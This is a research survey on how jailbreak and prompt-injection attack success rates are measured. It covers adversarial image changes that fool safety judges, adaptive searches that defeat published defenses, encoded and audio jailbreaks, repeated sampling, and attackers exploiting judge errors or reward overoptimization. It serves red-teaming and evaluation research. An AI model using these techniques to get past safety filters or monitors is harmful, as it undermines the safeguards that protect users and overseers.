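GuardReasoner flagged 73% of the combined harm, but it flagged harmless requests about as often. OmniGuard almost never raised a false alarm here but missed nearly all the combined harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 distinguished between the two sets, though neither would be accurate enough to use without correction. The two columns come from different datasets, so they are not the true and false positive rates of a single test. Language models also relabelled some of the benchmark's samples, which adds some uncertainty.

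### Misleading a judge of generated images

If the target generates images, the judge has to rate the image itself, and small changes to the pixels can alter the rating. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, built a framework called RobustMLLMJudge to measure how much. It covers 11 scoring procedures, six for image quality and five for safety, which fall into three families:

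- asking one or a few overall yes-or-no questions and using the probability of the answer as the score;
- breaking the description or safety policy into many small questions and combining the results;
- asking the model directly for a numerical rating.

Wang and colleagues ran each procedure on two small open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The quality test used 750 generated images. The main safety test used 750 unsafe ones, and a second dataset supplied another 1,000 unsafe images. They then altered the images in ten ways, from ordinary blur and noise to changes optimized to raise the judge's score while remaining hard for a person to notice. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher safety score means the judge rated the image safer.

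Ordinary blur and noise usually moved the scores by a few points, though blur sometimes lowered Qwen's by around ten. The strongest optimized change had far larger but uneven effects. It raised the average quality score from 63.0 to 98.6 under one procedure with LLaVA. With Qwen and a short direct prompt, it raised the average safety score of unsafe images from 27.9 to 83.3. But LLaVA's score rose only from 59.6 to 60.6 under a procedure that breaks the safety policy into parts.

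Models trained specifically to evaluate safety were vulnerable too, even though the changes had been optimized against other models. The average score rose from 26.5 to 60.7 for PerspectiveVision and from 34.8 to 61.7 for LLaVA-Reward. Both are built on the same model families as the models used to make the changes, which probably helped the changes work on them.

GPT-5's scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.70 points under three quality procedures. Changes this small would not affect any practical decision, although Wang and colleagues describe them as successful deception of a commercial model. The tests covered only image quality, so they don't show how GPT-5 would perform as a safety judge.

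In red-teaming, a change that makes the judge label an unsafe image as safe would hide a real success and lower the ASR. An attacker rewarded for successes would instead benefit from a harmless image that the judge labels as unsafe. The experiments did not include attempts to produce such images.

Under the same short prompt, LLaVA gave the 750 unaltered unsafe images an average safety score of 78.1, while Qwen gave them 27.9. The choice of model alone therefore changed the average score by about 50 points.

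### The same stored responses under four judges

Some disagreements between judges of multimodal attacks have nothing to do with the picture. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests as programming or logic problems and sent them to five vision-language models, with and without an unrelated picture. They also tested defenses, including ECSO, which has the model check whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, answer again from a caption instead of the image. ECSO had almost no effect on the disguised text alone. With the unrelated picture attached, it cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 83% to 10% for the programming disguise.

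Those figures came from one judge, GPT-5-nano with the HarmBench classifier's instructions. Zhang and colleagues then had three more judges, from three providers, score the stored responses from 40 test conditions with 100 requests each. The effect had the same direction and was statistically significant under all four judges. But for the programming disguise, the judges' ASRs differed by a factor of two to four on identical responses.

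The direction held because each comparison used the same requests and the same judge on both sides. A strict judge lowers both rates, so the gap between them narrows but doesn't reverse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 31% to 3% under one of the other judges, a drop of 28 percentage points compared with 73 under the original judge. Under both judges, about nine-tenths of the successes disappeared. The drop in percentage points therefore depends on the judge nearly as much as the rates do. Zhang and colleagues advise against comparing their ASRs with those of papers that used other judges.

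The judges disagreed mainly about partly completed code. The programming disguise gives the target an unfinished program and asks it to fill in the steps of the hidden task. The target may return a program that runs and has the right structure, with a slot for each step, but the slots contain nothing that would help anyone do harm. One judge counts this as compliance because the target attempted the task, while another counts it as a failed attack because the harmful content is missing.

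Zhang and colleagues say that whether an attack succeeded always depends on the judge, so the evaluator has to choose a criterion in advance. This choice affected their own results. When they tested an attack aimed specifically at ECSO, the judge counted 12 successes in 50 attempts, but most of these turned out on inspection to be empty programs.

Judges disagree less about other attacks. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* reports an ASR of 82.02% with one judge and 81.13% with a second judge on the same responses. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), all three judges agreed in 84.3% of cases, and only 3.8% of the disagreements were between refusal and compliance.

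### Errors elsewhere in the pipeline

A judge can also receive an inaccurate transcript. Speech must be transcribed before a text judge can read it, and a missing "not" can turn a warning into an instruction. When Pan and colleagues ran speech recognition on their synthetic audio, the transcript exactly matched the intended words for 98.4% of the clean clips and 95.2% of those with added noise. Text recognition matched for 97.8% of images with printed words and 96.5% of videos. They then corrected every mismatch. Real recordings would probably be harder than this computer-generated speech and printed text. But many of the mismatches may be trivial, since a single wrong letter prevents an exact match.

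Processing video takes a lot of compute, so a judge may receive only a sample of frames. Eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute clip are 7.5 seconds apart. Something that appears once for two seconds, at a random moment, has about a 27% chance of being in one of them (2 / 7.5). The judge can't detect anything that appears only between the sampled frames, so an evaluation of video should report how many frames the judge received.

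The target may also fail to read its input. If a picture is illegible or a recording is too noisy, the target's answer will be off-topic, and a judge will correctly call it harmless even though it shows nothing about the target's safeguards. Pan and colleagues therefore ask the target a separate, harmless question about what it perceives. Five language models compare its description with the text from which the input was made, and the majority decides whether the target understood. The conditional ASR then leaves out the inputs it didn't understand:

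conditional ASR = (harmful responses to understood inputs) / (understood inputs)

Suppose a target correctly interprets 50 of 100 inputs and gives harmful answers to 20 of those and to none of the rest. The ordinary ASR, which measures how often the attack worked, is 20%. The conditional ASR is 40%, which is closer to how the target behaves when it correctly interprets the request. The correction is imperfect because a target may describe a picture well when asked to and still misinterpret it during the attack. It also scores each target on a different set of inputs, which complicates comparisons between models.

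Filters can produce responses that look like refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's content filter returned nothing for 82% to 93% of the requests with the programming disguise sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted empty responses as refusals, which put the ASR close to zero, and excluded these conditions from their main analysis. The low rate is accurate if the target is the whole deployed service, including the filter, but most of those requests never tested the model itself. A filter that reads only text may also block a written request and let the same request through as an image. The model would then appear more vulnerable to images even if it treated both versions alike.

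A judge can receive only the beginning of a long response. Zhang and colleagues allowed the target models to write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the HarmBench classifier cut off its input at 2,048. If a target began with a long harmless preamble, the harmful part could have come after the cutoff, and the judge would have scored only the preamble.

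## How the search and its budget change the success rate

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate against a target would depend on how the attacker searches for a working input and how many attempts it gets.

### From a fixed list to a trained attacker

The simplest test involves no search. The evaluator sends every target the same list of prepared attacks and counts the harmful responses. A fixed list takes little compute, gives repeatable results and works well for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

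With repeated sampling, the attacker sends the same request many times, or many random variations of it. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. The attacker doesn't use failed responses to choose later attempts, so all the attempts could run at once.

Iterative refinement is the adaptive search that ARMS and IDEATOR use, in which feedback on one attempt shapes the next.

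Attacks that worked on earlier goals influence a trained attacker's first attempt at a new goal. The attacker may write a single attack without querying the target, or it may go on to refine its attempts.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed list of attacks can make a target look safer than it is. The attacks worked against older models, and developers may since have trained on them or on similar ones. The test also includes no further attempts at attacks that nearly worked.

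The strongest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.) Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used a loop that proposes attacks, scores them, selects the best and updates how it proposes new ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks. Other versions used reinforcement learning or the target's gradients. In a separate competition, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

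Two of the defenses make the user's instructions more prominent in the prompt. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2% against MetaSecAlign, a defense that trains the model on known attacks, while the search reached 96%. The search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters.

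False positives are unlikely to explain these jumps, because Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. But adaptation may not explain the whole increase. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so the adaptive attacker had more attempts as well as more information. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing success rates across defenses, because they tested each defense largely as its original paper had.

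Information about the defense can raise a search's success rate. MELON, a defense against prompt injections, runs the model a second time with a different instruction and looks for suspicious actions that recur. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full information. A search that adapts to the target's responses can therefore still do worse than an attacker who has studied the defense.

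*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a language model to attack an OpenAI model with the same number of queries. The attacker made either independent attempts or a sequence of attempts in which it could see the earlier results. The sequence had the higher success rate, especially when the number of queries was large. The attacker had no special training for the task, so the advantage came from the feedback. The goals were to make the target break a higher-priority instruction, so the size of the advantage may differ for harmful requests.

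A strong automated search can still miss weaknesses. On a subset of the scenarios in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The budgets weren't equal, since many people contributed to the human result. Still, a low attack success rate from an automated search reflects that search and its budget, and a better attacker may find more weaknesses.

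### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of a real success, regardless of the other attempts. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *K* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

best-of-*K* success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 0.98. A request that fails 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 attempts. (The formula describes real successes, but a judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts too.)

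If the attacker stops at the first success, the average number of attempts is [1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*] / *p*. In the same example, the average is about 98, a quarter of the maximum. A paper that reports only the average number of queries therefore understates the budget used to reach its ASR.

With iterative refinement, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. If *pⱼ* is the chance that attempt *j* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is:

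1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *p_K*)

Good feedback raises the later values of *pⱼ*, but poor feedback can lower them, for instance by leading the attacker to persist with an approach that doesn't work.

A success rate for a whole test is an average over goals, and goals differ in difficulty. For repeated sampling, the best-of-*K* ASR is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*K*, where *pᵢ* is the chance for goal *i*. This depends on how the chances are spread, as well as on their mean. Consider three imaginary targets, each tested on 100 goals, with a mean chance of 20% per attempt:

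| Chance of success per attempt | One-shot ASR | Best-of-10 ASR | Best-of-50 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every goal | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 80% for 20 goals, 5% for the other 80 | 20% | 52% | 94% |
| 100% for 20 goals, 0% for the other 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A one-shot test can't distinguish these targets, but an attacker with 50 attempts would achieve every goal against the first and only a fifth of them against the last. At a large budget, the success rate depends mostly on how many goals have a zero or near-zero chance of success on each attempt.

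Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4.1-mini as one of two targets. An attack that randomly alters the letters of the request had a lower one-shot ASR than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text added to the request. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and at 1,000 attempts it had reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM, both according to the HarmBench classifier.

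To avoid running 1,000 attempts on every goal, Feng and colleagues tried to predict the result from 100. Simply estimating each goal's chance of success from its 100 attempts and putting the estimates into the formula gives too low a figure, because a goal with no successes gets an estimate of zero and is predicted never to succeed. If its real chance is 0.5% per attempt, there is a 61% probability of seeing no success in 100 attempts, but a 99% probability of at least one in 1,000.

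Their alternative is to estimate the spread of the chances across all the goals together. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of goals that remain unachieved after *N* attempts is then roughly proportional to *N*^(−α). This leads to a simple prediction from a smaller number of attempts, *n*:

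ASR after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α

For example, if the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the share of unachieved goals should fall from 40% to about 20% after 1,000 attempts, which would raise the ASR to about 80%. A smaller α means more goals have a near-zero chance of success, so further attempts add less.

Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the predicted success rates for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. These tests covered only text models and one set of requests. The prediction also assumes that attempts are independent and that the chance of success for each goal stays constant, so it may not apply to an attacker that refines its attempts.

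### Repeated sampling as a baseline

Published comparisons don't always give each attack the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes one in which Huang and colleagues tested their method, Generation Exploitation, against GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

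Generation Exploitation keeps the request the same and varies the target's decoding settings. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they optimized the added string over 500 steps and took one response. They therefore compared something close to a best-of-392 ASR with a one-shot ASR, and the formula above shows how large a difference that alone can make. A more even comparison would take 392 of the strings that GCG produced during optimization and count a goal as achieved if any of them worked.

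The paper then tested how much the settings themselves contributed. It sent 100 requests to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, drawing 49 responses with each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 across most settings, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature, which controls how random the wording is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but over 49 attempts, many of the requests with a small chance succeed at least once.

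Another experiment tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods across eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal. They had counted only one response to each plain request, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When *Comparison requires valid measurement* sampled 50 responses to each plain request at a high temperature, the ASR was 0.83. The best published jailbreak had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

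The figures of 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges, so they can't show that the best jailbreak was hardly better than resampling. Some of the 160 requests were fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which probably raised both rates. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Whatever the model, if a new attack gets *K* attempts per goal, the plain request should get *K* attempts too, and the attack should beat that result.

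It can be hard to tell how a paper counted successes. Some papers use "Top-1 ASR" for the share of goals on which at least one attack worked, while others use it for the ASR of the single most successful attack. The two figures can be far apart, as they were in the ARMS results on StrongReject.

### Attacks made for one target

An attacker develops a direct attack against the model being tested, and a transferred attack against a different model. The evaluator then replays the transferred attack on the target. Most fixed lists consist of transferred attacks, which is another reason they can give low success rates. A transferred attack may fail because it relied on a weakness of the original model, even if the target has just as many weaknesses of its own.

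GPT-Red is an OpenAI model trained mainly to find prompt injections. It trains by self-play, in which the attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and each defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker became good mainly at attacking that defender and did worse against others.

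In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine unchanging defenders, then replayed the successful attacks on each one against the other eight. Many did not transfer well. The researchers see this as a strength, because it suggests that the attacker learned to look for each defender's specific weaknesses. It also means that an attack list built on one model can make other models look safer than they are. Running a separate search against each target avoids this problem.

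The attack success rate (ASR) can understate a model's weaknesses when the model has trained against the same attacker. OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, then had GPT-Red attack it in scenarios based on a public prompt-injection competition. The ASR was below 4%, lower than for earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the recorded human attacks from that competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. The scenarios were not part of the training, so the model's resistance extended beyond the examples it had trained on. But it had trained on many of GPT-Red's attacks, and an independent attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't look for. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for harmful content.

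Suppose a researcher tries 100 attack templates on a set of goals and reports the attack success rate (ASR) of the best one on the same set. Some of its lead over the others will be luck, and its ASR will probably be lower on new goals. Testing the chosen template on a second set of goals, kept aside until the choice is made, gives a fairer estimate.

### How researchers measure trained attackers

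An attacker trained with reinforcement learning may find one successful attack and keep repeating it. Researchers therefore often add a reward for diversity and report diversity along with success. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) identified three flaws in how earlier work had done this.

During training, a prompt gets a higher diversity reward if it differs from the prompts the attacker has already written. Some papers reported these rewards as their final measure of diversity, but the collection of earlier prompts grows throughout training, so the same prompt might score lower if it is written later. Zheng and colleagues instead recalculate the diversity of every prompt at the end, using the complete collection.

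Earlier evaluations also failed to filter out gibberish. A random string of words may be very different from every other prompt, and may even make a target produce abuse, so gibberish can improve both success and diversity scores even though no person would write it. Finally, earlier evaluations had no combined measure, so there was no agreed way to compare an attacker that led on success with one that led on diversity. Zheng and colleagues multiply each prompt's toxicity score by its diversity score and add up the results, leaving out gibberish and prompts below a toxicity threshold.

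Their measure covers every prompt the attacker wrote during training, so it mixes the weak early attempts with the later ones and describes the training run as a whole. Measuring how well the finished attacker performs would require stopping the training and testing it on new goals.

Zheng and colleagues also reimplemented five published methods with the same training algorithm, because small differences in the code can affect the results. In most of their experiments, for example, collecting 256 prompts before each update made training more stable than collecting 32 or 64. One method's apparent advantage over another may therefore come from such settings. All these experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as both attacker and target. The ranking of the five methods may not hold for larger models, although the flaws in the measures would affect an attacker of any size.

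### What the budget has to count

Two attacks with the same number of attempts can take very different amounts of time, especially if they involve media. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) measured success and time for 100 harmful requests on ten open models that accept speech. Three of their attacks reword the request once, and the other two try 20 recordings of it. Of those two, the acoustic search varies the voice, accent, emotion and language, while the signal search alters the recording itself, for example its speed or pitch.

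| Attack | ASR | Preparing the audio | Target | Judge | Total time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | 0.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Spoken jailbreak prompt | 17.6% | 6.3 s | 3.4 s | 1.0 s | 10.7 s |
| Request hidden among harmless content | 16.5% | 5.9 s | 4.3 s | 1.0 s | 11.2 s |
| Request placed in a story | 37.6% | 5.2 s | 5.5 s | 1.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Signal search, best of 20 | 22.3% | 33.5 s | 18.0 s | 6.9 s | 58.5 s |
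| Acoustic search, best of 20 | 45.8% | 43.5 s | 24.1 s | 7.3 s | 74.8 s |

The acoustic search has the highest ASR, but it takes about six times as long as the story. An attacker could use that time to try six different stories, and the table doesn't show what ASR that would give. The table also has no repeated-sampling baseline for the two searches. Twenty attempts would give an ASR of 77% if every plain request had the same 7.1% chance on each attempt, but still only 7.1% if the successes all came from requests that always work. The acoustic search's 45.8% lies between these figures, so it's unclear how much the changes of voice added to the effect of trying 20 times.

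The budget also affected how well a defense appeared to work. VoiceShield, a filter that screens the audio, cut the ASR of the spoken jailbreak prompts from 17.6% to 0.4%, but it cut the acoustic search's ASR only from 45.8% to 44.1%. An evaluator with the budget to run only the spoken prompts might have concluded that the filter solved the problem. A defensive instruction to the model lowered the acoustic search's ASR to 9.8%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%.

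Feng and colleagues recommend reporting such costs alongside the ASR. Times depend on the hardware, so an evaluation should also give counts that others can compare:

- **Target queries.** These include the queries used to develop an attack, even if only the last response counts. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG typically runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string. A "one-shot" ASR for GCG therefore says nothing about how much search came before the shot.
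- **Judge calls.** Generation Exploitation scores 392 responses to choose one, then judges that one again. A report should give both numbers, since the calls cost money and each one that steers the search is another opportunity for error.
- **Turns.** A conversation with ten turns may count as one attempt but need ten responses from the target. In ARMS, by contrast, turns can outnumber target queries.
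- **Generated media.** Preparing the recordings took up more than half of the acoustic search's time. When GPT-Red attacks through a picture, it can revise the image before submitting the final version, so the number of images submitted may be much smaller than the number generated.
- **Attacker training.** This includes the target and judge calls made during training, as well as the computing power. GPT-Red's training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

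The resources used for training are hard to compare with those used for a search because the attacker can reuse what it learned. Suppose that one attacker needs no training but uses 100 queries per goal, while another uses 50,000 queries for training and then 5 per goal. For 100 goals, the untrained attacker uses 10,000 queries and the trained one 50,500. For 1,000 goals, the figures are 100,000 and 55,000. The trained attacker uses fewer queries in total after about 526 goals, provided that it works equally well on all of them and the target doesn't change.

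## How search exploits the errors of its own judge

A false positive that hardly matters in a one-shot test can decide the result of a search, because the search continues until the judge marks an attempt as successful. Even an attacker that learns nothing will get false successes if it makes enough attempts. An attacker that learns from the judge's verdicts can also come to produce false successes more often.

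### False successes from repetition alone

Suppose a target never complies with a harmful request, and a judge mistakes 1% of its responses for successes, each independently of the others. The chance that the judge declares at least one success in *K* attempts follows the best-of-*K* formula, with the FPR in place of *p*:

1 − (1 − FPR)^*K*

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success against a perfectly safe target is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99.9% after 1,000. An evaluator who allowed 1,000 attempts per goal would therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100% for that target.

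| FPR per response | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Keeping the false ASR below 5% with 100 attempts requires a judge that errs on no more than about one response in 2,000. Of the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared, the HarmBench classifier raised the fewest false alarms, 6 in 992, or about 0.6%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one false success 45% of the time.

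Repetition also lowers the precision of the declared successes. Suppose a target complies half the time on 20 of 100 goals and never on the other 80. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and the search stops at the first declared success.

| Attempts allowed per goal | ASR | Real successes among those declared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.0 | 91% |
| 10 | 27.6% | 19.7 | 71% |
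| 100 | 70.7% | 19.8 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 19.8 | 20% |

By ten attempts, the search has achieved nearly all the goals it can achieve, and any further successes are false. The judge is equally accurate in every row, yet its precision falls from 91% to 20%, so precision measured in a one-shot test doesn't apply to a best-of-100 result.

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, which they often aren't. If a judge always misreads refusals about one goal and never errs on the others, more attempts add no false successes, because that goal counts as a success from the first attempt. Errors that depend on the wording of each response accumulate in a way much closer to what the tables show. An evaluator can find out which kind of error a judge makes by having it score many failed responses to the same goal.

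### An audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) by Leo Schwinn and colleagues looked for this effect in real attacks. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open-weight models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters and the largest with 32 billion. They used five text attacks:

- direct prompting, which sends the plain request repeatedly;
- GCG;
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to optimize the added string;
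- best-of-*N*, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at each request;
- PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt.

People then rated 6,642 responses for harm on a scale of 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model complied, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves, and workers on the Labelbox platform rated the other 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

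In the case that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, best-of-*N* had the highest ASR of all the attacks according to the judge, but its lead came from false positives. When they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack, best-of-*N* fell to last place.

The correction may be too harsh. The ASR is a share of goals, while the precision is a share of responses, and multiplying them treats every achieved goal as if it had only one flagged response. If each flagged response has a 20% chance of being real, a search that stops at the first one has a 20% chance of having achieved that goal. If the search continues and collects ten, the chance that at least one is real could be as high as 89% (1 − 0.8^10), or lower if the judge repeats the same mistake. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar calculation and recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal. Best-of-*N*'s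 last-place ranking therefore applies to a search that stops at the first flagged response.

The main claim is that judges in adversarial tests do only slightly better than a coin flip. It is based on four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) and 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of the direct-prompting responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B.

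However, people labelled only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongReject, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. If 9,000 of 10,000 responses are refusals, a judge that is right on 99% of the refusals and 50% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 94%, but it would score about 50% on a sample like this one. Near-chance accuracy therefore describes only the hard cases. These are still the cases that matter for a reported ASR, since every false success is a response that some judge flagged. The design also can't show how many real successes the first judge missed.

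*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of its data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If so, only about one in five of the responses that StrongReject flagged was harmful, although another mix of attacks would give a different share. (One passage puts the total at 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.) ICML, a machine-learning conference, has since accepted the paper, and the abstract there repeats the count of 6,642 and the near-chance claim.

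The audit also tracked the attacks during optimization. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, and Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the attacks may be optimizing for noise in the judge's scores. But their filter removed the early refusals, so the comparison can't show whether harmful responses became more common. It shows only that the flagged ones didn't become more harmful. They acknowledge that the filter probably explains the high level of harm at the start. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, although they should have if an attack were learning to exploit a judge.

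One result hints that optimizing against a judge can produce responses that are harder to judge. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.64 for ordinary GCG but 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, which optimizes against a judge. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result covers only one judge and one target model.

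Schwinn and colleagues also offer ReliableBench, a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on it is 70%, compared with 57% for all 100 requests (or 53%, according to a figure caption). Some of that gain is probably luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them. A benchmark of easily judged requests may also leave out subtle harms such as propaganda.

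### When the attacker learns from the judge

An attacker that learns from earlier attempts can raise the chance of a false success on each new attempt, which repetition alone doesn't do. If learning raised that chance from 1% to 10%, 50 attempts would produce at least one false success 99% of the time instead of 39%. Measuring the judge's false positive rate on ordinary responses would not reveal this increase, because the attacker has changed which responses the judge scores.

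Reinforcement learning also rewards attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. This can cause judge overfitting, in which the search judge's score rises without a matching rise in real successes. Judge overfitting can also occur when the attacker's weights don't change. In ARMS, for example, a failed attack that the judge wrongly gave a 5 would stay in the memory indefinitely, because no later attack could score higher.

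The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and then supply the reward for training a language model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They used its "gold" scores to label the training data for smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

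They did this in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *R* is the average gold score, measured from that of the starting model, so *R*(0) = 0.
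- *d* is the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀). This measures how far the probabilities of different answers under the optimized model, π, have moved from those under the starting model, π₀.
- α determines how quickly the gold score improves.
- β determines how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that improvement.
- log is the natural logarithm.

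Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which makes *d* about 1.2 for 10 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

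Both curves peak, the best-of-*n* curve at *d* = α/(2β) and the other at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Past the peak, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The equivalent in red-teaming would be an attacker that achieves fewer goals the longer it trains, while its reported ASR goes up.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the share of any apparent gain that is real is:

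Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the true score still rises, but only half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall in the true score must come from noise with a different distribution or from some other breakdown of the proxy. Normally distributed errors would therefore exaggerate an attacker's progress but not reverse it.

Reinforcement learning had to move much farther from the starting model than best-of-*n* to reach the same point, so the distance *d* can't be used to compare the two methods. Penalizing this distance had much the same effect as stopping early. Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

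Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With *M* pairwise comparisons to learn from and a limit *B* on the KL divergence, they prove under simplified assumptions that the average gain in true score is at most:

σ √(2 × min(*B*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data part of the limit comes from the number of relevant responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many normally distributed scores exceeds the average by a limited amount. Once *B* exceeds the logarithm, the data contain no more information for further optimization to use.

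Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. If *p* is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, the predicted pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had earlier found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

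All of this work studied the quality of ordinary answers and treated a model or GPT-4's preferences as ground truth. It gives good reason to expect a search judge's scores to drift away from real successes, but nobody can use α and β from these experiments to correct an ASR.

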